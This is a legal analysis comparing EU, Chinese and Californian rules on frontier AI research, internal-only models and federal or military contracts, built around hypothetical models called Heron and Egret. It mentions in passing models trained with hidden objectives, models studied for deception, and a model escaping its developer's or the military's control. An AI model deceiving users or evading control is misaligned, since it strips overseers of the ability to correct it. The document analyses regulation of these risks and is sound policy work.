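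Under these tests, AI research would be scientific if it took place in controlled conditions and at laboratory scale, and did not aim to improve the developer's models, products or training methods. His main examples are research on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as a hidden objective, so that they can study it, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a model performs internally. In one interpretability project, OpenAI trained models with an architecture similar to the outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero, which made the computations easier to separate. Research on making better use of computer chips, or on a training method that patches weaknesses in current systems, would be product-oriented.

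Pistillo himself doubts the test of scale. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous, but it is not a product. The AI Act also has no equivalent of the one-tonne-a-year limit, since lawmakers set computing thresholds for other purposes but none for science. The test of purpose is more useful, but it becomes vague when a general finding is used in a later model. For example, an AI system might propose a new learning method purely as theory, and the company might then build its next product on it.

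Data-protection law suggests a much broader meaning. Recital 159 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls for a broad interpretation of scientific research that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. Under this interpretation, a company's research unit can do scientific research even if the company hopes to profit from it. According to Pistillo, the legal scholar Michèle Finck has drawn parallels between the GDPR and the AI Act. Wernick and Meding note that some commentators already accept that a unit such as Google Health could sometimes qualify under the AI Act.

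Bizzaro and Napolitano explain that the GDPR relaxes certain rules for research but requires safeguards, such as anonymisation and an assessment of proportionality. Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts research from the entire Act, and the only condition is the research purpose. A broad definition of research is therefore less risky in the GDPR, which still regulates the researcher, than in the AI Act.

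Supporters of the broad reading have a good textual point, however. Recital 25's sentence on product-oriented research covers research "regarding AI systems or models", which is work done on a system before release. It doesn't directly address the use of a finished system, which is the subject of Article 2(6). But according to the same recital, any other system used for "any research and development activity" remains subject to the Act, and this would have little effect if all research and development were scientific. Pistillo's reading therefore seems to fit the Act's purpose better, though the Court of Justice could decide otherwise.

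### A model built only to do AI research

Suppose the company behind Heron, the hypothetical frontier model, trains a second model called Egret with more than 10^25 operations. Egret does only AI research. It proposes training methods, writes the code to try them and reports what worked. Researchers in the company's Dublin office use it through an internal tool, and the company never intends to sell it.

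On Pistillo's reading, Article 2(6) does not exempt Egret, because Egret's work goes into the next Heron and that makes it product-oriented. Article 2(8) exempted its development, but only until the Dublin staff began to use it, because a provider that uses its own system in the EU puts it into service. Under Recital 97, Egret also counts as placed on the market once it is built into a system that is in service. The company would then have to meet the duties for models with systemic risk. Those duties matter more here than the rules for high-risk systems, which cover fields such as policing, education and employment but not AI research.

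Much of this argument rests on Recital 97, which Pistillo uses to treat a model that never leaves the company as one that is on the market. Yet he refuses to let Recital 109 widen the exemption in Article 2(6). He answers that a recital may clarify a definition, and that the definition of "placing on the market" is open enough to need clarifying. The company would reply that Article 3 requires supply on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, and that letting its own staff use a tool is not supply in any ordinary sense. Recital 97's exception for purely internal processes helps the company less, because it may not extend to models with systemic risk.

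Pistillo also objects that, under the company's argument, the Act would apply to a modest internal system built on a narrow model but not to the most capable models, which companies often use internally first. This objection supports changing the law as much as it supports his reading of it.

If "scientific" has its GDPR meaning, it covers privately funded technological development such as Egret, and Article 2(6) exempts Egret for as long as it is used for nothing else. The exemption also covers its output, so the company could use Egret's findings in Dublin without bringing Egret under the Act.

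| What the company does | Pistillo's reading | Reading based on the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Trains and tests Egret before staff use it | Exempt until use begins | Exempt |
| Has Dublin staff use Egret to design the next Heron | Covered | Exempt |
| Has Dublin staff study a small model that they trained to deceive | Exempt | Exempt |
| Lets Egret answer customers' support questions as well | Covered | Covered |
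| Sells the next Heron in the EU | Covered | Covered |

The dispute has practical consequences in the second row. A version of Heron adapted for research would be even harder to classify, because the company built the model for general sale and only the system around it for research. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo thinks the "or" might allow one to be exempt without the other.

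Neither reading matters if Egret and its output stay entirely outside the EU. Even if the company's researchers all work in San Francisco, the Act could apply if they share Egret's results with colleagues in Dublin.

### Duties during development

A company that plans to sell its model can rely on the Article 2(8) exemption while training it. Yet under Recital 114, providers of models with systemic risk should assess and reduce those risks "along the entire model's lifecycle". Under Recital 115, they should also ensure cybersecurity over the same period, where appropriate.

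Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the lifecycle of a model begins at the start of the large pre-training run that gives the model its general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come earlier. The lifecycle includes everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. Throughout, the provider must apply its copyright policy and continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

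The duty to notify starts even earlier, because companies allocate computing power in advance and the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large run begins. Heron's makers would have had two weeks to notify the Commission once their estimate exceeded the threshold, and they would have had to explain how they reached the figure. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold should keep monitoring its computing use in case the total rises. A company that argues its model should be exempt from the systemic-risk rules must still follow them while the Commission decides.

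The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which providers may follow to show compliance, is more explicit. Pistillo quotes its statement that the lifecycle includes development before a model reaches the market. Signatories commit to continue development only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. They must also outline their development plans for the next six months, including any other AI models they intend to use. If Egret were helping to improve Heron, the Commission could learn about it from Heron's paperwork even if Egret were exempt.

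All of this is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), under which the Act does not apply to development before release, and with Article 3(63), under which an unreleased model isn't yet a general-purpose one. The usual solution is to say that releasing a model makes its developer answerable for how it was built. Article 2(8) then protects experiments that never lead to a release, but a company that releases a model must be able to show that it managed the risks during development. It can't produce those records afterwards if, for example, nobody tested the model halfway through training.

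This explanation works better for some duties than for others. Early notification has the firmest basis, because Article 52 requires it once a provider knows that a model will pass the threshold. The duty to assess risks during training depends more on recitals, non-binding guidelines and a voluntary code. A company that hasn't signed the code could argue that the Commission has no power over a training run until release. If it abandoned the model, it could argue that it never became a provider, since the Act defines a provider partly by its placing a model on the market. The Commission would have a much harder case against that company than against one that sells the model and can't account for its development.

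### Evasion by companies, exposure of academics

Critics of the research exemptions make two opposite complaints. Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, asked in the title of a 2023 paper whether the exemption was "a mechanism for regulatory arbitrage", meaning a way to use gaps in a law to avoid its stricter rules. She was writing before lawmakers agreed the final text. According to Aalborg University's announcement of her seminar, *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), she started from the view that the drafters had not recognised that modern research involves many disciplines and a mixture of public and private bodies. A company that works with a university can describe a joint project as science for as long as doing so benefits the company.

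*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) identifies three categories of "avoision", conduct by which companies might defeat a law's purpose without clearly breaking it. The first concerns the Act's scope. Meszaros and colleagues describe the most obvious route, in which a company develops a model as scientific research and later turns it into a product. The scientific label helps such a company less than it appears to, because Article 2(8) already exempts most commercial development before release and the Act applies to the product either way. The label helps more if the company never releases the system but keeps using it, as with Egret, or uses it on real people and calls this a study.

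Wernick and Meding, by contrast, argue that the exemptions protect academics too little. AI researchers routinely publish code and models alongside their papers, and major conferences such as NeurIPS encourage this. But uploading a model to a public repository can count as placing it on the market, so an academic could lose the exemption by following normal scientific practice. Fines for breaching the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million, and universities can be fined too. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a later position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, raises the same concern.

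Academics' best defence is that publishing the model behind a paper is not a commercial activity. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, supply is commercial if it happens in a business-related context, which depends on factors such as how regular the supply is and what the supplier intends. Charities that only occasionally supply goods fall outside this definition. Wernick and Meding are not persuaded, because non-profit bodies can still act commercially and because they think the Act treats professional work in general as commercial activity. Their reading seems too broad for a doctoral student who uploads one model, but more plausible for an institute that maintains models for industry.

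The risk also depends on what the researcher publishes. The Act's duties for models apply only to general-purpose ones, and a small academic language model will usually fall below the European Commission's rough threshold of 10^23 operations. The Commission raised that figure after a public consultation, partly because several of the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it considered these unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. Publishing a demo is riskier than publishing weights, since adding a user interface turns a model into a system. A large academic consortium faces more risk, and Wernick and Meding give the example of Bloom, an open model with 176 billion parameters that might be general-purpose. Even then, an open licence would remove most of the documentation duties unless the model carried systemic risk.

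Kostov (2026) traces the weak protection to the words "sole purpose", which separate pure science from research with some product in view. The same words cause trouble for honest researchers in mixed projects, some of whom must find an industrial partner to get public funding. Article 2(6) doesn't depend on who pays for the research, although Bizzaro and Napolitano blame an outdated division between commercial and non-commercial research. For Meszaros and colleagues, the deciding question is whether the purpose is exclusively research, and an organisation's public or private status is only an indication, so a company laboratory can pass the test and a university spin-off project can fail it.

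Wernick and Meding want the EU to amend the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation confirming researchers' freedom to publish. Until then, they advise academics to publish models rather than systems, restrict them to research use and require anyone who downloads them to accept those terms, though they admit this works poorly for general-purpose models. A freedom to publish could also help a frontier company release a commercial model as a research artefact. They therefore suggest labelling such releases "pre-compliant research publications" and barring developers of commercial systems from using the route to escape their duties, but someone would still have to decide which papers from a company's research unit count as science.

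## China drops non-public research from its generative AI rules, 2023

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published a draft of its generative AI rules on 11 April 2023. The draft mentioned those who develop the technology as well as those who use it. The final Interim Measures, released on 13 July, dropped the reference to development and expressly exempted organisations that offer no generative AI service to the public in mainland China.

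### From the April draft to the July rules

Whether the draft covered non-public research depends on how Article 2 is translated. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translate it as covering "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" and, separately, the provision of services to the public. In that version, the rules would have applied to a laboratory that built a model and kept it internal. The Chinese original links the two parts, covering those who develop or use generative AI products *in order to* serve the public. PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives the same reading. On that reading, the draft never covered purely internal research, and the July text changed less than the English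 translation suggests.

The draft still left companies unsure whether it covered non-public services, because it did not define "the public". It also counted as a provider anyone who offered chat or content generation, even through a programming interface, and did not specify that the customers had to be members of the public. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, had asked whether the draft would cover a service licensed to a single private company for its own staff. The July exemption largely answers that question. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) write in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, that the exemption greatly reduces the compliance burden while a model is in development and reassures companies that want to use generative AI internally.

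The regulators also softened the duties of providers that serve the public. An exempt developer takes on these duties if it later launches a service for the public.

| Subject | April draft | July Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Provider must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
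| Unlawful output | Provider must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Provider must stop it, correct the model and report it, with no deadline for the correction |
| Users' real names | Required | Not required by the Measures |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Suspension or termination, plus a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, in grave cases | Suspension in serious cases, with no fine |

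### An exemption based on the audience

Article 2 limits the Measures to public services in mainland China and leaves news, film and artistic work to any special rules the state has made for them. It then exempts industry associations, enterprises, education and research institutions, public cultural bodies and related professional bodies. The list ends with "etc.", so other organisations may also qualify. Exempt organisations may research, develop and use generative AI without following the Measures. The only condition is that they have not provided a generative AI service to the mainland public.

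The list of organisations has little legal effect. As PwC points out, the first sentence of Article 2 already limits the Measures to public services, so anyone who serves a narrower group is outside them, whether or not the list includes that kind of organisation. Neither a government ministry nor a lone programmer currently needs the exemption for non-public work. PwC suggests that the regulators may have named the listed organisations to leave room for separate laws about them.

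The purpose of the work does not affect whether the exemption applies. A company can use an internal frontier model to design its next commercial product and stay exempt, but a university that puts a research chatbot online for anyone in China must meet the providers' duties. Egret, the hypothetical model that does only AI research, would be exempt whether or not its work counts as scientific. It would stay exempt after staff began using it every day, because the exemption covers use as well as development.

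The Measures also apply only to services offered to people in mainland China. A Shanghai company that offers a public chatbot only to people in France is exempt. Foreign companies are covered if their services are open to users in mainland China, and the CAC can ask other agencies to block a foreign service that breaks the rules. Sun and Zeng think the regulators included foreign companies because Chinese users were getting around those companies' restrictions, for instance by buying ChatGPT logins on the shopping site Taobao.

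The final text still does not define "the public", and it gives no number of users at which an invitation-only trial becomes a public service. Sun and Zeng cite an expert opinion, published on the CAC's WeChat account, that supports exempting internal use and supply from one organisation to another. A developer that licenses its model to a bank for the bank's analysts is therefore probably exempt, although the opinion is not law, even though the regulator published it.

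If the bank then builds the model into an app for its customers, it provides a public service and must comply. The developer's position is less certain. PwC reads the final text as covering only those who serve the public directly, which would leave the developer out, but Article 22 counts supply through a programming interface as providing a service. A developer that opens its interface to every programmer in China would therefore be unwise to rely on PwC's reading, while one that supplies a single bank has a better case for being exempt. Even if the developer is exempt, the bank has reason to ask how it built the model, because Article 7 requires providers to use foundation models from lawful sources.

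According to Sun and Zeng, China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, apply whether the users are individuals, companies or the public. A supplier with only corporate customers may be exempt from the Interim Measures but still have duties under those rules. However, the earlier rules govern internet information services, so they do not easily apply to a model that runs only on its developer's own computers.

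### Why the regulators narrowed the rules

Industry objected to the draft. The consultation ran until 10 May 2023, and Sun and Zeng attribute several of the changes to comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes affiliated with government bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to a China Daily article (2023), the draft's duties on research, development and training were likely to carry heavy transaction and social costs.

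The CAC drafted the April text alone, but six more agencies signed the final one, including the ministries responsible for science and industry and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy. Agencies often join in this way in Chinese rule-making. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* describes how the CAC circulates a draft to other ministries before and after public consultation, and how a ministry that co-signs may get a provision of its own in return. When the antitrust authority joined the rules on recommendation algorithms, for example, the final text gained a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices. The science and industry ministries had an obvious interest in keeping laboratories out of a content regulator's rules. But the CAC approved the Measures internally on 23 May, less than two weeks after the consultation closed, so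 it may have accepted the narrower scope before the other agencies signed. Sheehan says that most of the drafting of the earlier AI rules took place in private, and the published record of this one does not show who asked for the exemption.

The government explained the change in terms of industrial policy. An official question-and-answer text, which appears in the Fushun government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, begins with an instruction from the Communist Party's Politburo to value the development of artificial general intelligence, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. The final Measures also cite the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as a legal basis, which the draft did not. Jia and Wang (2023) note in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* that Premier Li Qiang met leading internet companies the day before the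 release and encouraged them. Duan and colleagues also point to American restrictions on advanced chips. China was already struggling to buy the hardware, so it had little reason to make training harder through regulation.

Besides serving industrial policy, the exemption suits the harms the Measures address. The official text lists false information, violations of personal information rights, data security problems, and bias and discrimination. Political content was a central concern, and a model cannot spread forbidden political content to people who have no access to it. Public access is a sensible dividing line for a rule about what people read and see, and a regulator can check it more easily than a company's intentions.

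The same line makes little sense for dangerous capabilities. A model that can find and exploit software flaws can do so before any public launch, whether for its developer's staff, for a thief who copies its weights, or by itself if it escapes its developer's control. The first official check under the Measures may come only when the developer prepares a public service, and its employees could have used the model for a year by then.

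Zhang (2024), a legal scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Interim Measures offer the Chinese public little protection and serve mainly to signal support for the industry. In a newspaper article the year before, Zhang (2023) had predicted that the rules would help Chinese AI companies in the short term, but that shielding large companies from accountability could entrench them and eventually stifle innovation. Neither argument is specifically about unreleased frontier models. But Zhang also fears, according to the University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*, that senior policymakers may notice the harm from AI too late to reverse it. This concern applies to unreleased models because an exemption for everything before public launch makes late discovery more likely, unless some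 other rule requires a check inside the laboratory.

### Ethics review inside the laboratory

China's 2023 Measures for the Ethical Review of Science and Technology apply to research itself, whether or not it is public. They rely mainly on institutions to review their own projects, but outside experts also review a list of high-risk activities. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), the list includes AI that can mobilise public opinion, make decisions with a high degree of autonomy or integrate deeply with humans.

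The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments have since issued a version specifically for AI. They adopted it on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026). It was published and took effect on 2 April, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a law-firm commentary by 段, 王 and colleagues (2026). The AI ethics measures cover scientific research and technological development in China, by companies as well as universities, that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. A frontier developer that is exempt from the Interim Measures because it has no public users may therefore still need an ethics review.

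To start the review, the person in charge of a project applies to the organisation's ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if there is no suitable committee. The application must describe the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected uses, and include a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members must attend the meeting, and the committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it. It checks approved projects at least once a year in most cases, and can suspend or end them. If a project's risks are no greater than those of daily life, two members can decide under a simplified procedure.

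Several of the review criteria would suit a frontier model. The committee must consider whether the system can withstand extreme conditions and interference, whether users can control it and intervene, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies. But the criteria don't require testing whether the model can hack or help someone make biological weapons, and they set no level of risk at which a committee must refuse a project. The review also relies heavily on the developer's own staff. The AI ethics measures require organisations to ensure that the committee can work independently, but this is hard to guarantee when it is reviewing the company's most valuable project.

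Outside experts review the committee's decision for only three kinds of development, according to China Electronics News: human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models and applications that can mobilise the public or guide social consciousness; and highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks. A large language model meant for a chatbot probably belongs to the second kind even before release, since the list refers to development. An internal model that writes code and can break into networks fits less easily. It might count as a highly autonomous system, but only if a computer network counts as a "setting with safety risks". The ministries can change the list, so they could add such models to it.

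According to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026), a project can skip the expert review if it already meets the conditions of another regulatory approval. A public chatbot may qualify because its provider has to file the algorithm and pass a security assessment. A model that never reaches the public goes through neither procedure, so if it is on the list for expert review, it cannot skip the review this way. However, according to Geopolitechs, companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, so a company that never files one can more easily neglect the review.

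In *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), the official news agency Xinhua called these rules a "trial guideline", which misleadingly makes them sound optional. "Trial" means that the government expects to revise the rules. The provisions saying that organisations "shall" establish committees and that project leaders "shall" apply for review are binding. Others are only advice, such as those that encourage companies to help write ethics standards or to seek certification for their management systems.

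The reviews will take longer to put into practice. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot programme, first in the provinces and cities that host national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The duty to hold a review already applies nationwide, but developers outside those regions may have more trouble finding a service centre to carry one out.

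### Data, networks and exports

The exemption in Article 2 removes only the duties in the Interim Measures, so China's general laws on data and networks still apply to a non-public training run. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a laboratory that trains on personal data needs consent or another legal ground, even if it never releases the model. The Data Security Law covers the collection, storage and use of data, with heavier duties for data that the state classifies as important. It also requires research on new data technologies to benefit society and respect social ethics, a binding duty but one too vague to give developers much guidance.

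The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to protect their networks, including companies' internal computing clusters. Amendments in force since January 2026 added an article on AI, which directs the state to support research on algorithms and the building of computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article places no new duties on developers, but it gives regulators a statutory basis for more detailed rules, which could cover unreleased models.

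A Chinese company needs a licence to transfer controlled dual-use technology abroad, and a separate list restricts the export of certain AI techniques, including some used for personalised recommendations. A developer that serves only foreign customers can therefore fall outside the Interim Measures but still need an export licence. These laws protect personal data, networks and state interests, but they do not require a developer to find out whether its model is dangerous.

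### Military AI

The Interim Measures have no military exemption, but the armed forces hardly need one because the Measures cover only services offered to the public. An army that uses a language model to plan supply routes does not offer such a service, and neither does a contractor that builds the model only for the army. A contractor that also runs a public chatbot must comply with the Measures for the chatbot, but not for its army work. The result is similar to the EU's military exclusion, but China did not have to define a military purpose to reach it.

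The Data Security Law leaves the protection of military data to rules that the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, is to make on the basis of that law. The Cybersecurity Law does the same for military networks. Military data is therefore regulated, but not by the civilian agencies that supervise companies. Neither law specifies what the commission's rules must contain, and neither provision assigns responsibility for evaluating a military AI model or approving its use.

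The AI ethics measures are less clear about military research. The article on their scope makes no exception for it, and the duty to set up a committee extends to companies and "other entities". Read literally, the measures require a review when a private company develops a battle-planning model. But a civilian committee may be unable to review a classified project, because the application must describe the algorithms, the data and the intended users, and the law on state secrets may prevent the company from disclosing them.

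China has said more about military AI to other governments than in its domestic rules for developers. In a December 2021 position paper submitted to the UN talks on conventional weapons, it called on states to keep weapon systems under human control and ensure that new weapons comply with international humanitarian law. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These political commitments about weapons do not oblige a Chinese laboratory or military unit to test a frontier model or report its failures.

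## California and other US states choose partial exemptions, 2024 to 2026

California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws, and none has a general exemption for military AI. But a developer that works for the federal government can leave certain risks out of its assessments and withhold certain facts from the public. In California, it can also disregard a duty that strictly conflicts with its federal contract. Only New York exempts academic research by name.

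### Federal contracts and research in SB 1047

California's legislature wrote its first federal-contract clause for SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. Developers would have needed cybersecurity measures, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol before they trained a large model. These duties would not have applied to a product or service to the extent that they "would strictly conflict" with a contract between the developer and a federal body. They would still have applied to every use outside the contract, even if a federal agency had already trained or used the same model.

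The clause covered only the section of the bill containing these safety duties. The whistleblower protections were in another section, so a federal contract could not have displaced them. The bill did not cover government bodies that trained their own models, because it regulated "persons", defined as individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations.

SB 1047 had no exemption for universities or for science. The bill required developers to assess whether a model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, before using it. The only exceptions were for uses "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model, or for complying with the law. A developer's chemists would therefore have needed the assessment before using the finished model to design a catalyst, even for purely scientific research. The bill's cost threshold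 gave universities more protection, since a newly trained model was covered only if the computing cost more than $100 million.

### What SB 53 kept and what it added

Senator Scott Wiener, who had proposed SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in 2025. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), it was largely a whistleblower bill until July, when he added transparency duties. The final act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the strict-conflict test but moves it to section 5(d), where it applies to the whole act, including the whistleblower protections.

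SB 53 omits SB 1047's paragraph on uses outside the contract. With an ordinary contract, the omission probably makes little difference, because section 5(d) still sets the act aside only "to the extent" that it conflicts with the contract. It could matter if the contract also restricts what the company may disclose about its commercial model, for example by forbidding it to publish test results for the model underlying the agency's version. The company could then argue that SB 53's duties do not apply to the commercial release, whereas SB 1047 would have kept its duties for that release in place.

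SB 1047 would have required developers to show the Attorney General their unredacted protocols on request. SB 53 adds national security to the grounds for redaction but gives the Attorney General no express right to see the full text outside a lawsuit.

Lawmakers also added an exemption for "lawful activity of the federal government" late in the process. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Other changes removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

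### Lawful activity of the federal government

This exemption removes a type of risk from the definition of catastrophic risk. Suppose the US military lets Heron, the hypothetical frontier model, attack an enemy's power grid without meaningful human supervision, and more than 50 people die. If the attack was lawful, the company did not have to assess that risk under its framework, and the deaths do not count as harm from a catastrophic risk.

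The exemption does not cover everything that happens on a federal computer. If a thief steals the military's copy of Heron and uses it to attack a hospital network, the attack is not a federal activity, so the company should have assessed that risk. An accident in which Heron evades the military's control during a lawful operation is harder to classify. The company could argue that the risk came from the operation, and the Attorney General could answer that losing control of the model is not part of any government activity.

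The duty to report incidents is partly independent of the exemption. Critical safety incidents include loss of control of a frontier model and theft or alteration of its weights, if either causes death or bodily injury. Neither definition refers to catastrophic risk, so the company must report such an event even if it happens during a lawful federal operation, unless reporting strictly conflicts with its contract.

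The word "lawful" is hard for developers to apply. A company may not know whether a secret operation is legal, particularly if the government's legal opinion is classified. SB 53 does not specify whether the company may rely on an agency's assurance. The exemption also covers only the federal government, not California's own police.

### A version for one federal agency

The company now retrains Heron on classified documents, removes some of its refusals and supplies the resulting model only to a federal intelligence agency. SB 53 has no special rule for models customised for government, so the company's duties depend on the law's ordinary definitions.

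The agency's version is a frontier model, because the retraining adds to Heron's computing total. A much smaller model that the company trained to imitate Heron, for use on laptops in the field, might not be one, because its own training run could use far fewer than 10^26 operations.

Supplying the agency appears to count as deploying the model. Deployment requires a "third party", a term SB 53 does not define, but an agency is separate from the company in the ordinary sense, and the definition of "deploy" has no exception for governments. Section 5(d) supports this reading, because lawmakers would have had less reason to write it if supplying a federal agency never counted as deployment. In that case, a federal contract could not conflict with the duty to publish a transparency report. It could still conflict with other duties, so the argument is not conclusive.

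Sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation is not deployment, so government scientists can test the version for dangerous capabilities before the company publishes anything, and the agency's engineers can help build it. It is less clear whether a trial counts as deployment if analysts use the model for real intelligence work while the agency decides whether to buy it. The company could call the trial an evaluation, but that description becomes less convincing the longer the analysts depend on the results.

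#### Who decides whether the version is substantially modified

If the company has already published a report on Heron, it needs another one only for a "substantially modified version". SB 53 does not define this phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they determine when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. The company therefore writes, publishes and applies its own test, and the Attorney General can sue if the company does not follow it.

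A company that measures modification by the additional computing used might conclude that the agency's version is essentially the same model, because removing refusals takes little computing. A test based on what users can get the model to do would probably lead to the opposite conclusion. The act does not prohibit either test. A court would have to decide whether the Attorney General can challenge a company's test as too lenient or can only enforce the test the company chose.

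The company has less freedom to leave government versions out of its framework entirely. SB 53 requires a framework that "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models", with no exception for models sold to the government. The framework could set different safeguards for approved government users, as long as it describes how the company manages the risks. A company that publicly promised every customer the same safeguards and then removed them for an agency could also violate the act's ban on materially false statements.

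#### What the company must publish

If a report is due, the company must publish it by the day it supplies the model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer such as Heron's must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework.

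Even basic facts can be sensitive, since a list of languages might reveal which countries the agency is watching, and the intended uses might reveal what it plans to do there. The company can redact such details without an official's prior approval where national security requires it or to comply with federal law, including the rules on classified information.

In its summary of the act, the law firm Goodwin (2025) says that the right to redact also covers the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. The act's text does not clearly support this, because it allows redactions when a developer "publishes documents", and these summaries are confidential. If the firm is wrong, a company with classified information in a summary would have to rely on section 5(d) or on federal secrecy law.

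#### What creates a strict conflict

Section 5(d) requires a contract between a federal body and the frontier developer itself. Neither an official's request nor a company's own secrecy policy is enough. If a defence contractor holds the federal contract and buys the model from the developer, the developer's agreement is with the contractor, so on a literal reading section 5(d) does not apply.

The act does not define "strictly conflicts". The natural meaning is that the company cannot obey both the contract and the act, however hard it tries. Section 5(b) supports this narrow reading because it requires courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. The right to redact also supports it, since a company that can satisfy the agency by blacking out some lines need not drop the whole report. On this reading, the wording of the contract would have the following effects.

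| What the contract requires | Probable effect on the duties for the agency's version |
|---|---|
| Protect classified details | No conflict: the company redacts them |
| Get the agency's approval before publishing | No conflict unless the agency withholds approval |
| Never reveal publicly that the version exists | Transparency report gives way; confidential reports to the state do not |
| Disclose nothing about the version outside the federal government | Reports to the state give way as well |
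| Remove a safeguard that the company's framework requires | Duty to follow that part of the framework gives way |

Some duties would still apply under a contract that forbids all disclosure outside the federal government. The 24-hour warning of an imminent danger to life need not go to a Californian authority, so the company could satisfy both the contract and the act by reporting to a federal law-enforcement agency. Whistleblowers could still take their concerns to a federal authority, even if the contract prevented them from going to the state's Attorney General. The company must also still follow its framework to manage catastrophic risks from the version, because a promise of secrecy does not prevent that.

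Section 5(d) is not limited to defence and intelligence agencies, and it does not require an agency to have a security reason for its terms. It also does not exclude terms that the company proposed. A company and a willing agency could therefore draft a contract to create a conflict, and a court would have to decide whether to honour it.

The state would struggle to detect such an arrangement. A developer that redacts a report must normally indicate what kind of material is missing, but one that relies on section 5(d) need not notify anyone. The Attorney General might never see the contract or learn that the version exists. The company formally has more duties than it would under the EU's military exclusion, which exempts military uses as a whole, but California depends on the company to compare the contract with the act honestly.

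### Research under SB 53

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not depend on why someone trains a model. A non-profit laboratory that used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model for studying how deception develops in language models would qualify, even if it never let anyone else use the model.

A developer's duties would depend mainly on its revenue. MultiState noted that the July 2025 draft had no dollar threshold, so a small laboratory would have faced the same rules as a large company. Lawmakers later set different rules for the two. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

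Below that line, a developer has only the duties common to all frontier developers. These include publishing transparency reports, reporting incidents, and not making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers also must not retaliate against employees responsible for managing that risk for reporting a serious danger or a violation. A small laboratory that uses its own model every day without deploying it therefore has almost nothing to report unless a serious incident occurs.

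The civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. If the laboratory ignores an incident, it breaks the law, but the Attorney General cannot obtain a penalty from it under SB 53. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue a developer of any size, and the court can award legal fees.

SB 53's revenue threshold is a poor substitute for a research exemption. It counts all annual gross revenue, not just income from AI, so a research university with tuition fees, grants and a hospital could exceed $500 million and have to meet every duty. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold little would stay below the threshold, because investment is not revenue, even though the start-up may be much closer to building a dangerous model.

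Few universities train models on this scale, however. An academic who fine-tunes someone else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer only if the computing that the academic has used or intends to use reaches the threshold. Most academic work therefore falls outside the definition, without any test of whether it is scientific.

Companies can also share frontier models with researchers before release. If Heron's developer lets a university test whether the model deceives its users, the developer has probably not deployed it, because the primary purpose is evaluation. If the developer lets the university's biologists use Heron to analyse genomes, that is not evaluation, and the developer must publish a report. California's definition of deployment depends on why the developer shared the model, while the EU's research exemption depends on whether the whole project is scientific.

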